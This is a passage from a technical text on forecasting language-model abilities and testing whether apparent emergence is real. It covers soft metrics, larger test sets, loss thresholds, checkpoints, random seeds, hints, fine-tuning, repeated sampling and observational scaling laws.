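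Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled emergence, and some evidence against the scoring explanation was already in Wei and colleagues' paper. They had rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. They had also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks. It fell even among models whose accuracy was no better than chance, which seems to support the scoring explanation. But on the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the loss on the wrong answers fell too. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially.

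A soft metric can improve without the model getting better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, a tester should track both the probability of the correct option and the gap between that probability and the probability of the most likely wrong option.

Written answers have a similar problem because their tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.9 on ten-token answers might always miss the tenth token and get the rest right, which gives an exact-match rate of zero. Or it might get nine answers in ten completely right and the rest completely wrong, which gives a rate of 90%. In long addition, the difficult token might be a digit that depends on a carry, and edit distance could improve for a long time without the model getting any better at carrying. Zhao and colleagues use a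 stricter soft metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

If a soft metric that covers the difficult part of the task improves steadily while the hard score is flat, scoring probably explains most of the jump, and the developer can try the two-step forecast described earlier. If the soft metric also stays flat and then bends sharply, scoring alone doesn't explain the jump. Results can also fall between these two cases, as on Wei and colleagues' three tasks with written answers, where the loss improved early but also bent visibly where accuracy began to rise sharply.

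An apparent jump may also come from the choice of questions or prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly. It also recommends comparing prompts with and without worked examples, because some of what looks like a new ability may be the model making better use of the examples.

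### Taking more samples

A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of getting every question wrong on a 200-question test. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues generated additional arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model they tested, including the smallest, scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula $p^L$ implies.

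Multiple-choice tests pose a different problem, because guessing alone earns a substantial score. With four options, a test needs about 7,500 questions for a score one percentage point above chance to be two standard errors above it. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues examined had 32 questions, so a single answer moved the score by about 3 percentage points.

A graph can also include too few models to show whether a jump is real. In Wei and colleagues' graph for the MMLU exam questions, the scores of DeepMind's Gopher models rise from chance at 7 billion parameters to well above it at 280 billion, and the larger model used 43 times as much training compute. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the gap in compute is 66-fold. Because there are no models in between, the graph doesn't show whether the scores rise suddenly or steadily.

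If testing on more questions reveals low but rising scores, the curve looked flat only because the original test had too few questions to detect them. If the small models still score zero on 3,000 questions, their success rate with that prompt and those tools is probably below about 0.1%.

### Plotting against loss instead of size

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same pretraining loss as a larger one trained on less, so researchers can test whether an ability depends on size or on how well the model predicts text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Models with equal loss had similar benchmark scores whatever their size. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain threshold, which remained with continuous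 metrics. They proposed calling an ability emergent if only models with loss below a threshold have it.

Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on Wikipedia text and got much the same curve as when they plotted them against compute. That comparison can't separate the two, because perplexity and compute moved closely together in the Gopher and Chinchilla models.

If models of different sizes gain the ability at the same loss, the ability depends on loss rather than size. More data or better training could then give the ability to a model that seemed too small for it, and a rule based only on parameter count would miss that model. If they gain it at different losses, the general loss doesn't capture something relevant, such as how much of the training text resembles the task. The comparison only works for models trained on similar data and measured on the same validation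 text, because the choice of text changed the results of Lourie and colleagues so much in the previous section.

Even a reliable threshold only describes when the ability appears and doesn't explain why the score bends there. A developer can still use a known threshold by watching the loss throughout a run and starting careful testing as the loss approaches it. This doesn't work for an ability that no model has yet shown, because its threshold is unknown.

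### Testing closely spaced checkpoints

A family of models may have only four or five sizes, but a developer can save hundreds of checkpoints from one training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such checkpoints to find out how quickly a skill arrives. They studied Pythia, a set of public language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the prompt gives a sequence and then repeats it without its last token, which the model has to supply.

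They looked for the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable. Some seeds never reached this point at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run. Since this probability is a soft metric, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

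The researchers traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of the network that compute how much information each token should receive from each earlier token. Before the jump, the two heads illustrated in the paper spread their attention fairly evenly. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the team ran the checkpoint from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 heads with those from the checkpoint just after it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the earlier network was already nearly able to do the task. Similar replacements worked for repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people receives something in a sentence.

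This is good causal evidence for a narrow claim. The researchers' main analysis used one prompt per task, and they chose the heads with the largest individual effects on that same prompt. When they tried several prompts for the copying task, the jumps came at different times. A benchmark that averages many questions could therefore rise gradually even if the model learned each one abruptly. The models also all had under a billion parameters, and the tasks were elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

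Their artificial tasks help explain why progress can be invisible for so long. In one, the model receives 16 random bits and has to predict 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and the model has to learn which three. Identifying only two of them doesn't help, because the unknown third bit leaves the answer at fifty-fifty. During training, the loss plateaued for long periods, then suddenly dropped on one output bit as the attention heads began attending to the right inputs. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct inputs from the start, learning was smooth and almost immediate. With 32 bits and without this bias, the model learned almost none of these tasks within 10,000 steps.

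Checkpoints can also reveal grokking, a delayed jump that Power and colleagues described in 2022. For example, a small network trains on some of the possible sums of numbers on a clock face. It soon memorises those but gets nearly all the others wrong. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises abruptly to nearly 100%. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish this from the jumps in their own experiments, where the training loss falls suddenly. In grokking, the training loss has already levelled off by the time the network starts to generalise, so a developer who watched only that loss would have no warning.

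Measurements inside a network can show progress before its accuracy improves. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small network did modular addition by representing the numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies. They then measured, at checkpoints from training, how well the network would do using only those frequencies and how much worse it would do without them. These measures were already changing while accuracy on unseen sums was still flat. But the researchers had to understand the finished mechanism before they could design the measures, so the method is of little help with an ability that no model has yet acquired.

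The choice of measure can also easily bring back the original problem. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report an early transition from fragments to coherent words that the loss curve did not show. Part of their evidence is the number of correct words, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the scoring explanation applies to that part as much as it does to exact match in arithmetic.

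If a skill grows gradually across training checkpoints but jumps between model sizes, the likely reason is that the tested sizes are far apart. If the skill rises suddenly across checkpoints on a suitable soft metric, something did change suddenly in that run. In another run of the same size, the change may come at a different point or not at all.

### Repeating the run with other seeds

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size, differing only in their random seeds. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of networks scoring above 20% rose mostly gradually, as did the average score of those networks. On a second task, counting from one number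 to another, they used 250 seeds per size and found one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

The experiments are still consistent with a threshold. Networks that were highly successful at addition appeared quite suddenly at three layers or, in the experiments that varied width, at two attention heads per layer. Most networks succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum. A graph with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high, and a developer relying on it might wrongly assume that a smaller model could not have the skill.

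Over part of the range of widths, wider networks did worse at counting on average because fewer of them learned to count beyond the training length. Among those that did learn, performance kept improving with width. Some falls and recoveries on other benchmarks might have a similar cause, but showing this would require many runs of much larger models.

To check whether the scoring had created the clusters, the researchers switched to the loss on the worst token. The two clusters remained for addition. On the counting task, the cluster of failures became more spread out but still formed a visible bump.

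Training hundreds of large language models was too expensive, so for a more realistic test the team used Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with the half-billion-parameter version. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero on MMLU. At 10%, the runs split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. When the share was above 20%, every run scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about 25% or higher in every run with the 10% mixture. The smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions also formed clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster ($p < 0.001$).

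MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of 25%. The runs that scored near zero were failing to answer in the required format, and the clusters differed mainly in whether a run had relearned that format. Only scores above 25% reflect some recovered knowledge. Resetting two layers of a trained model also creates less variety than training from scratch would. The experiment shows that chance can produce an apparent jump on a widely used benchmark, but not that models acquire knowledge of law or medicine by chance.

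In a third experiment, networks trained from 80 random seeds per setting learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main auxiliary. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Three-layer networks clustered around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each applied one rule consistently. A forecast of the six-layer networks' average score could therefore be accurate without matching any individual network's score.

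If the jump comes at about the same model size for every random seed, there is probably a real capacity threshold. If it comes at different sizes for different seeds, and the share of successful runs grows with size, a single run is a poor guide to what models of that size can learn. Ruling out the second possibility takes many runs. If each run has a 10% chance of learning a skill, three runs have only a 27% chance of including a success, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

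Training a frontier model 29 times is too expensive, so the evidence for chance comes from small models. How much chance affects today's largest models is an open question. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that success becomes more reliable with size, but also that models of every size have some skills near the limit of what they can learn. A developer can test an existing model directly, so other seeds matter only when the developer uses that model to predict another.

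### How sudden skills can add up to a smooth loss curve

Michaud and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2024) for why pretraining loss could fall so smoothly even if models acquire skills suddenly. They suppose that a language model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, and learns each one abruptly. Some quanta help predict a great many tokens and others very few.

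Let $p_k$ be the share of tokens that need the $k$-th most useful skill, and suppose that this share falls as a power law, $p_k = k^{-(1+\alpha)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that lacking the right skill adds an amount $\Delta$ to the loss on a token. After the model has learned the $n$ most useful skills, its average loss is

$$L(n) = E + \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; E + \frac{\Delta}{\alpha Z}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

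If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its number of parameters, this has the same form as the scaling laws in the previous section. Each new skill removes only about $\alpha/n$ of the remaining avoidable loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a thousand skills already learned, that is 0.01%. A forecast of total loss accurate to 0.2%, like the one for Delphi, could be off by as much as twenty such skills contribute. Yet if every question on a benchmark needs the same new skill, learning it could raise the score from near zero to near 100%.

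Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models abruptly learn to continue numbered lists, one of the skills that Michaud and colleagues had identified. Zhao and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5 also fit the idea that models learn in discrete pieces, since models trained from different random seeds formed a single smooth cluster on pretraining loss but not on MMLU. Neither result shows that most of what a language model learns comes in such pieces. Skills that improve gradually would also add up to a smooth loss curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence either way.

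### When only a complete answer is useful

A common reply to the scoring explanation is that the jump still matters, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong place. For someone who needs a whole ten-token answer to be right, going from 35% to 90% is a large change, even though per-token accuracy rose only from 0.9 to 0.99. On longer tasks, the steep rise comes at a higher per-step accuracy. With a hundred steps, 0.99 per step gives 37%, and the model needs 0.999 to reach 90%.

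This reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't show that nobody could have predicted the jump. If the underlying improvement is smooth, someone measuring the right soft metric could have had a chance to predict it. The metric would have given some signal, though the forecast may still be poor because small errors matter most where the curve is steepest.

The reply also depends on whether the benchmark's scoring rule matches the real task. A grader that rejects "1,000" because the answer key has "1000" is stricter than almost any user would be. With such a grader, a jump could mean only that the model has learned the expected format, as in much of the Qwen2.5 experiment.

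Many real tasks also allow more room for error than a single exact-match attempt. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time succeeds at the whole task 35% of the time, but if it catches and repairs half of its errors, this rises to 60%. Repeated attempts also help anyone who can easily check the results. At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If an attacker can retry a dangerous task and check the results this way, the model may already be useful to them while its benchmark score still rounds to zero. A safety team that waits for single-attempt scores to jump would then react too late.

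## Forecasting tasks on which small models score zero

The main methods described earlier for forecasting accuracy require some models that already score above zero, and a frontier developer may have none.

Suppose that models trained with $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ operations all score zero on a test of 250 problems, and the developer plans a model with $10^{23}$. Here are two curves that fit those results:

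$$\sigma\big(3(\log_{10}C - 22)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\big(3(\log_{10}C - 25)\big).$$

Both curves predict scores so close to zero for the small models that three scores of zero are unsurprising. For the planned model, the first curve predicts 95% and the second predicts 0.2%. Something similar happened when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a hard school maths competition. The sigmoid predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

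Before looking for a remedy, the developer should check that the zeros reflect the model's ability. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports coding tests in which one model scored zero because an overloaded server was refusing requests. The model scored 35% when the tests were repeated without this problem.

### Giving small models part of the solution

Van Adrichem's team makes a benchmark easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level $H$. At $H = 0$ the benchmark is unchanged. They tried three kinds of hint:

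- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt, and $H$ is the fraction shown.
- Masking shows the whole solution but replaces a random share of the words, $1 - H$, with a placeholder.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. At every step, the software adds $H$ times the teacher's token scores to the small model's own scores before picking a token.

For truncation and masking, the researchers remove the final answer so that the model can't simply copy it.

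Accuracy rose smoothly with $H$, even in models that scored near zero without hints. With half the words of each GSM8K solution masked, every Delphi model with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scored above 7%. Without hints, the Delphi models stayed near zero until about $10^{22}$ operations. The small models' hinted scores therefore show a trend that is missing from their ordinary scores.

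To use that trend, the team fits one formula, the floored sigmoid, to all the small models at all hint levels:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\Big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma\big(\beta_1\log_{10}C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3\big)\Big).$$

$A$ is the highest accuracy the curve can reach and $B$ is its lower end. $F$ is a floor, so accuracy can stay flat until the curve rises above it. $\beta_1$ sets how far ten times as much compute moves a model along the curve, $\beta_2$ does the same for one unit of hint, and $\beta_3$ shifts the whole curve. For example, if $\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 8$, raising $H$ by 0.25 helps as much as ten times the compute. The forecaster fits these constants to the hinted scores of small models, then sets $H = 0$ and enters the large model's compute to predict its accuracy without hints.

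This works only if hints and compute trade off at roughly the same rate everywhere above the floor. The researchers checked this by drawing lines of equal accuracy on a graph of compute against hint level. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, the lines for the Qwen3.5 models were nearly straight and parallel. On GSM8K with masking, the lines flattened out among the smallest Delphi models, so the formula is only approximate there.

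Their best forecast used logit mixing on the Delphi models. The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the worked solution in its context. They tested the small models at 29 hint levels and fitted the formula to those trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations. The forecast for the largest model, trained with a thousand times more compute, was within 3 points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

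The paper's opening figure appears to contradict this, because its caption describes the ordinary sigmoid as overshooting. The figure uses only the three smallest models, which had about 5,600 times less compute than the largest. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't comment on the difference, but the choice of models probably explains it. These models score between 0.5% and 2% without hints, so small random differences can make the fitted curve rise steeply or stay almost flat, and the direction of the error is weak evidence about the method.

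The team held out the largest Delphi model's score from the fit, but that model already existed, and they chose the formula after looking at hinted results for the whole ladder. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast registered before training, such as Marin's forecast of the loss.

Across nine choices of which Delphi models to include, the average error was 3.3 points and the worst was 6.6, so the result was not just one lucky fit. These low errors depended on averaging three seeds at each compute budget below the largest. With one seed per budget, the average error was 10.2 points, so a developer using this method should plan for repeated small runs.

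Truncation and masking are easier to apply because they need no teacher. On the Delphi models, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation gave forecasts that were too high at long range, and the researchers averaged the two. The average beat the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons across Delphi and four families of post-trained models. Over all the families and benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3. I put less weight on the results from the post-trained families, because they are small and weren't built as ladders.

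Some hints can't improve a forecast. For example, if software replaces a model's answer with the correct one with probability $H$, a model with accuracy $a$ without the hint scores $H + (1-H)a$. Every model with $a = 0$ then scores $H$, so the hinted test adds no information. A useful hint has to separate models that score zero without it, which it can do if some of them use it better than others.

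Logit mixing can also rank these models in the wrong order. Smaller Qwen2.5 models did better than larger ones at intermediate hint levels because their predictions were less confident, so the same $H$ gave the teacher more influence over them. Rescaling the teacher's scores mostly fixed this, but the team designed that correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

All three methods require verified solutions. For AIME and HLE, the team got these from frontier models and kept only solutions with correct answers. The team included an HLE question only if a model could produce such a solution, so the test leaves out questions that none of these models could solve. For a task beyond every current model, a human expert would have to write the solution.

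### Fine-tuning small models on the task

A developer can also train the small models on examples of the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this training lets weaker models score above chance, and that more examples extend this to even weaker models. They use this shift to estimate how capable a model must be to score above chance without the training.

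They take checkpoints from a pretraining run and fine-tune each on different amounts of task data. For a checkpoint with pretraining loss $L$ and $D$ training examples, they fit

$$\text{accuracy} = s + m\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\,0\big), \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + E_0.$$

Accuracy stays at $s$ until the loss falls below $E(D)$, then rises with slope $m$. $E(D)$ is higher when the number of examples, $D$, is larger, so models with a worse loss can do the task. To forecast an ordinary model, the researchers lower $D$ to the small number of examples in its prompt. $E(D)$ is then the loss at which the ability should appear, and a scaling law can convert that loss into model size or compute.

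They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical). By leaving out later checkpoints, they found that the method could predict the jump with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and only 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

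An error of 0.1 would mean more than a doubling in model size on the scale of Snell and colleagues' second experiment, which converts a fall in loss of 0.15 into an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Most of their errors were well below 0.1, but the method only forecasts a few-fold ahead.

The second experiment used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the Llama 2 models score at most 0.16%. The researchers forecast that accuracy would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

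Snell and colleagues use the method to predict when a score should start to rise, but they make no serious attempt to predict how high it will go. The method can still help developers choose training data. They correctly predicted which of two versions of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would improve on MMLU at a higher loss. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the jump, and they doubt that the method works as well for agents, whose tasks may combine many skills. A few hundred examples can teach a model to answer one kind of question, but may not be enough to teach it to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over a long task.

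### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

Some models score zero only because they were given too few attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets a model attempt each problem until it succeeds $r$ times, usually once or twice. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. Hu, Liu and colleagues stop after about 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates as low as about 0.001%.

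Stopping at the first success biases the estimate upwards, because an early lucky success counts for a lot. If the true rate is $p$, the average of $1/K$ is

$$\frac{p\,\ln(1/p)}{1-p},$$

which for $p = 0.1\%$ is about 0.7%. Waiting for more successes reduces the bias but takes proportionally more attempts.

They forecast with the same form of law as Krajewski and colleagues, but with the number of parameters in place of compute. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. The larger model succeeded on 5.990% of attempts at the programming problems in HumanEval, and the forecast was 5.987%. The paper's abstract reports this deviation of 0.05%, which was the best of four results. The same method was off by 1.7% on a test of understanding dates, by 3% on HumanEval with a second family of models, and by 19% on naming the film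 described by a row of emoji. These errors are relative to the true rate, and even the largest was tiny in percentage points.

The researchers got the best forecasts by fitting a separate curve to each problem, because easy problems improve at smaller model sizes than hard ones. If small models had too few successes on a problem, the researchers estimated its success rate from the loss on a reference answer. This more accurate version therefore needs a reference answer, although the method can be used without one. The researchers also extrapolated only a short way, from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters.

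Hu and colleagues then tried eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns that the model had to pick up from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates grew faster with size than the law predicts, so a forecast fitted to the small models would have been too low, which is the more dangerous error for a safety team. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit of 100,000 attempts, so their measured success rates were still zero.

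The answers must also be hard to guess. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions and films whose titles are common words, such as "It". Even for free-form answers, the ranking of weak models can depend on how the tester counts successes. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE, once by average score and once by the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.62 for five attempts and 0.05 for fifty.

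### Starting a base model partway through a task

A developer may want to know which base model (a model without post-training) will become the best coding agent, but base models often can't operate the harness. Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and five scored zero. The sixth, from the Qwen 3.5 family, scored 20.2%, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth among the six post-trained models.

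The researchers instead start from successful runs by strong agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They replay each run and use the task's tests to find the decisive step, the first code change after which the tests pass. The base model then receives everything up to that step. They test it in three ways:

- They measure the probability it gives to the successful change, in bits per byte.
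- They ask it to choose between that change and three alternatives that failed the tests.
- They let it continue from that point up to 32 times and run the tests on each result.

The team compared these measures with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the corresponding post-trained models, for ten model pairs. With runs from a separate benchmark, DeepSWE, the rank correlations were 0.964 for the probability, 0.867 for the multiple-choice test and 0.951 for the continuations. The best ordinary coding benchmark reached 0.830, and HumanEval had a correlation of −0.394. Measuring the probability of every step, rather than only the decisive one, gave 0.915.

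Yu and colleagues used only ten models and give no confidence intervals. By a rough standard calculation, the 95% range around 0.867 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. Another reason for caution is that even a flawed test can rank models almost correctly when they differ a lot in general ability. Yu and colleagues checked APTBench, an earlier test for base models, and judged 43% of its software questions invalid because the marked answer was wrong or not the only right one. Its average software score still had a rank correlation of 0.879.

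The post-trained models also came from different companies with different training methods. To control for this, the team gave three base models identical further training. The models then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%, and all three measures had ranked them in that order using runs from the SWE-Pro benchmark. Some measures matched this order less well when the team used runs from other benchmarks. A random ordering of three models would be correct one time in six, so this result adds only a little support.

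This method predicts a ranking after post-training, not a score, so forecasters can't use it to tell whether the next, larger model will pass a given threshold.

### Tasks with no worked solution

The four remedies differ most in what the developer must already have:

| Method | Needs | Predicts | Reach in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | A verified solution to every problem | The large model's score | 1,000 times the compute |
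| Fine-tuning | Saved checkpoints and hundreds of examples | The loss at which the score starts to rise | About 2 to 4 times the compute |
| Repeated sampling | A cheap automatic check and answers that are hard to guess | The large model's score | 1.6 times the parameters |
| Agent runs | Successful runs by stronger agents and automatic tests | The order of base models after post-training | Ten pairs of models |

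Hints extend forecasts by far the furthest, but they require a full solution to the task. For the abilities that most worry safety teams, there is often no full solution, or it would be dangerous to write one and put it in thousands of prompts, as with a complete guide to making a weapon. Fine-tuning has the same problem, and it also produces a model that is better at the dangerous task.

Repeated sampling looks more suitable because its basic form needs only a way to recognise success, but it costs too much for most long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at a cyberattack exercise used by the UK AI Security Institute costs roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dollars. A hundred thousand attempts would cost 300 to 500 million dollars. Small models are cheaper to run but succeed less often, and for laboratory work there may be no automatic way to check for success.

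Successful agent runs could serve as hints for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish the task, much as Yu and colleagues do, but they haven't tested this on agents or on dangerous abilities. The method would also need at least one successful run, by a stronger agent or perhaps a human expert.

Evaluators can avoid needing a complete success by splitting a long task into milestones and testing each stage separately, starting from the state an agent should have reached by then. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with a four-stage task of implementing a research paper. Two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided attempts at every stage. By combining the results from the stages, Phuong and colleagues put the upper limit on the chance of completing the whole task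 below one in 2,700. Forty failures at the whole task would have supported an upper limit of about 9%.

That much lower limit comes from multiplying the four stages together, so it depends heavily on how closely the prepared states resemble those an agent would reach by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites work by Højmark and colleagues (2024) in which milestone estimates could understate success on the full task. For instance, an agent might succeed without completing a stage the evaluators thought necessary.

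The milestone result also describes existing models rather than the next one. A developer could try to forecast each stage separately, using hints where experts can safely write a solution and repeated sampling where attempts take few resources. None of these researchers tested that combination, and errors in the stage forecasts would multiply. If the true success rate at each of four stages were 40% and the forecast for each were 30%, the forecast for the whole task would be 0.8% instead of 2.6%.

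## Forecasting from models already released

Most people who want to forecast AI abilities can't train a series of small models of increasing size, and they rarely know how a company will build its next system. But they can use the models that companies have already released. Hundreds of these have public benchmark scores, and for many open models an analyst can estimate the training compute from published parameter and token counts. However, companies train their models with very different methods, so the points on a plot of score against compute are too scattered to form a clear curve.

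### Reducing many benchmarks to a few abilities

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) assumes that all models share a few underlying abilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. The laws are "observational" because they come from studying existing models instead of training new ones.

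They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models (the first component), then the one that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first component gives positive weight to all eight benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general ability. The second contrasts maths and programming with common-sense questions, and the third mostly reflects programming.

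For a model $m$ in family $f$, trained with compute $C_m$, the method uses two equations:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{accuracy}_m \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha).$$

$S_m$ is the list of the model's three component scores. The parameters $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are specific to each family and describe how ability rises with compute. Ten times the compute raised the first component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. The parameters $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are specific to the new task and the same for every family, so an analyst can estimate them from all the models at once. The straight-line relation to compute fits each family well, but this is a weak test because most families have only a few model sizes.

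To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. For unscrambling words, one of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the fitted curve was

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(2.00\,x - 6.11), \qquad x = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\text{equivalent compute}}{10^{21}}\right).$$

The smallest Llama 2 model used $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which gives 9%. A model equivalent to ten times that compute gets about 44%, and one equivalent to a hundred times gets 85%.

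The researchers fitted this curve only to the 47 models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2. On the 30 stronger models, its typical (root-mean-square) error was about 6 points, compared with 11 for a curve based on raw compute. For two-digit multiplication, the researchers used a lower cutoff and left GSM8K out of the inputs, but the error was still smaller than with raw compute, at about 10 points compared with 35.

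With dozens of models on each graph instead of a few, the apparent jumps on these tasks become smooth sigmoids, though they can still be very steep. On the fitted curve for three-digit subtraction, a model goes from 10% to 90% with about six times as much equivalent compute, so anyone who looks at only one model per generation would still see a jump.

The method also worked on agents. On AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, a curve fitted to weaker models predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a typical error of 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, a similar collection, the error for GPT-4 was 6 points. HumanEval had the largest weight in both predictions. Three held-out results are too few to show how often such predictions fail. The researchers also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.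 They report that the forecasts held up, though four months is a short time to test them.

An observational law mostly predicts performance on a hard task from performance on easier ones. The analyst needs the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, or its compute and its family's efficiency, which is unknown for a new family. The law also stops working once the best models score near the maximum on all the benchmarks it uses. It is therefore most useful just after a release, when someone has run the standard benchmarks and is deciding whether to pay for more expensive tests.

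### The best score attainable at a given compute

For questions about risk, the average model matters less than what a skilled person could get out of a given base model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate this from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. They look for the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute fall below, and they call the resulting curve a capability boundary:

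$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} C), \qquad b \ge 0.$$

The fitting procedure places the curve at the 98th percentile by penalising each model above it by 0.98 times its distance from the curve and each model below it by 0.02 times its distance. A model above the curve counts 49 times as much as one equally far below, so about 2% of models end up above the fitted curve.

They avoid using the highest score at each compute level because one odd model could determine it. Their example is Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when the next best model built from the same base scored 36%. Such an isolated result may come from training on the test questions, since other people usually reproduce a real improvement in method.

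At $10^{24}$ operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on the hardest level of MATH (competition problems), and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

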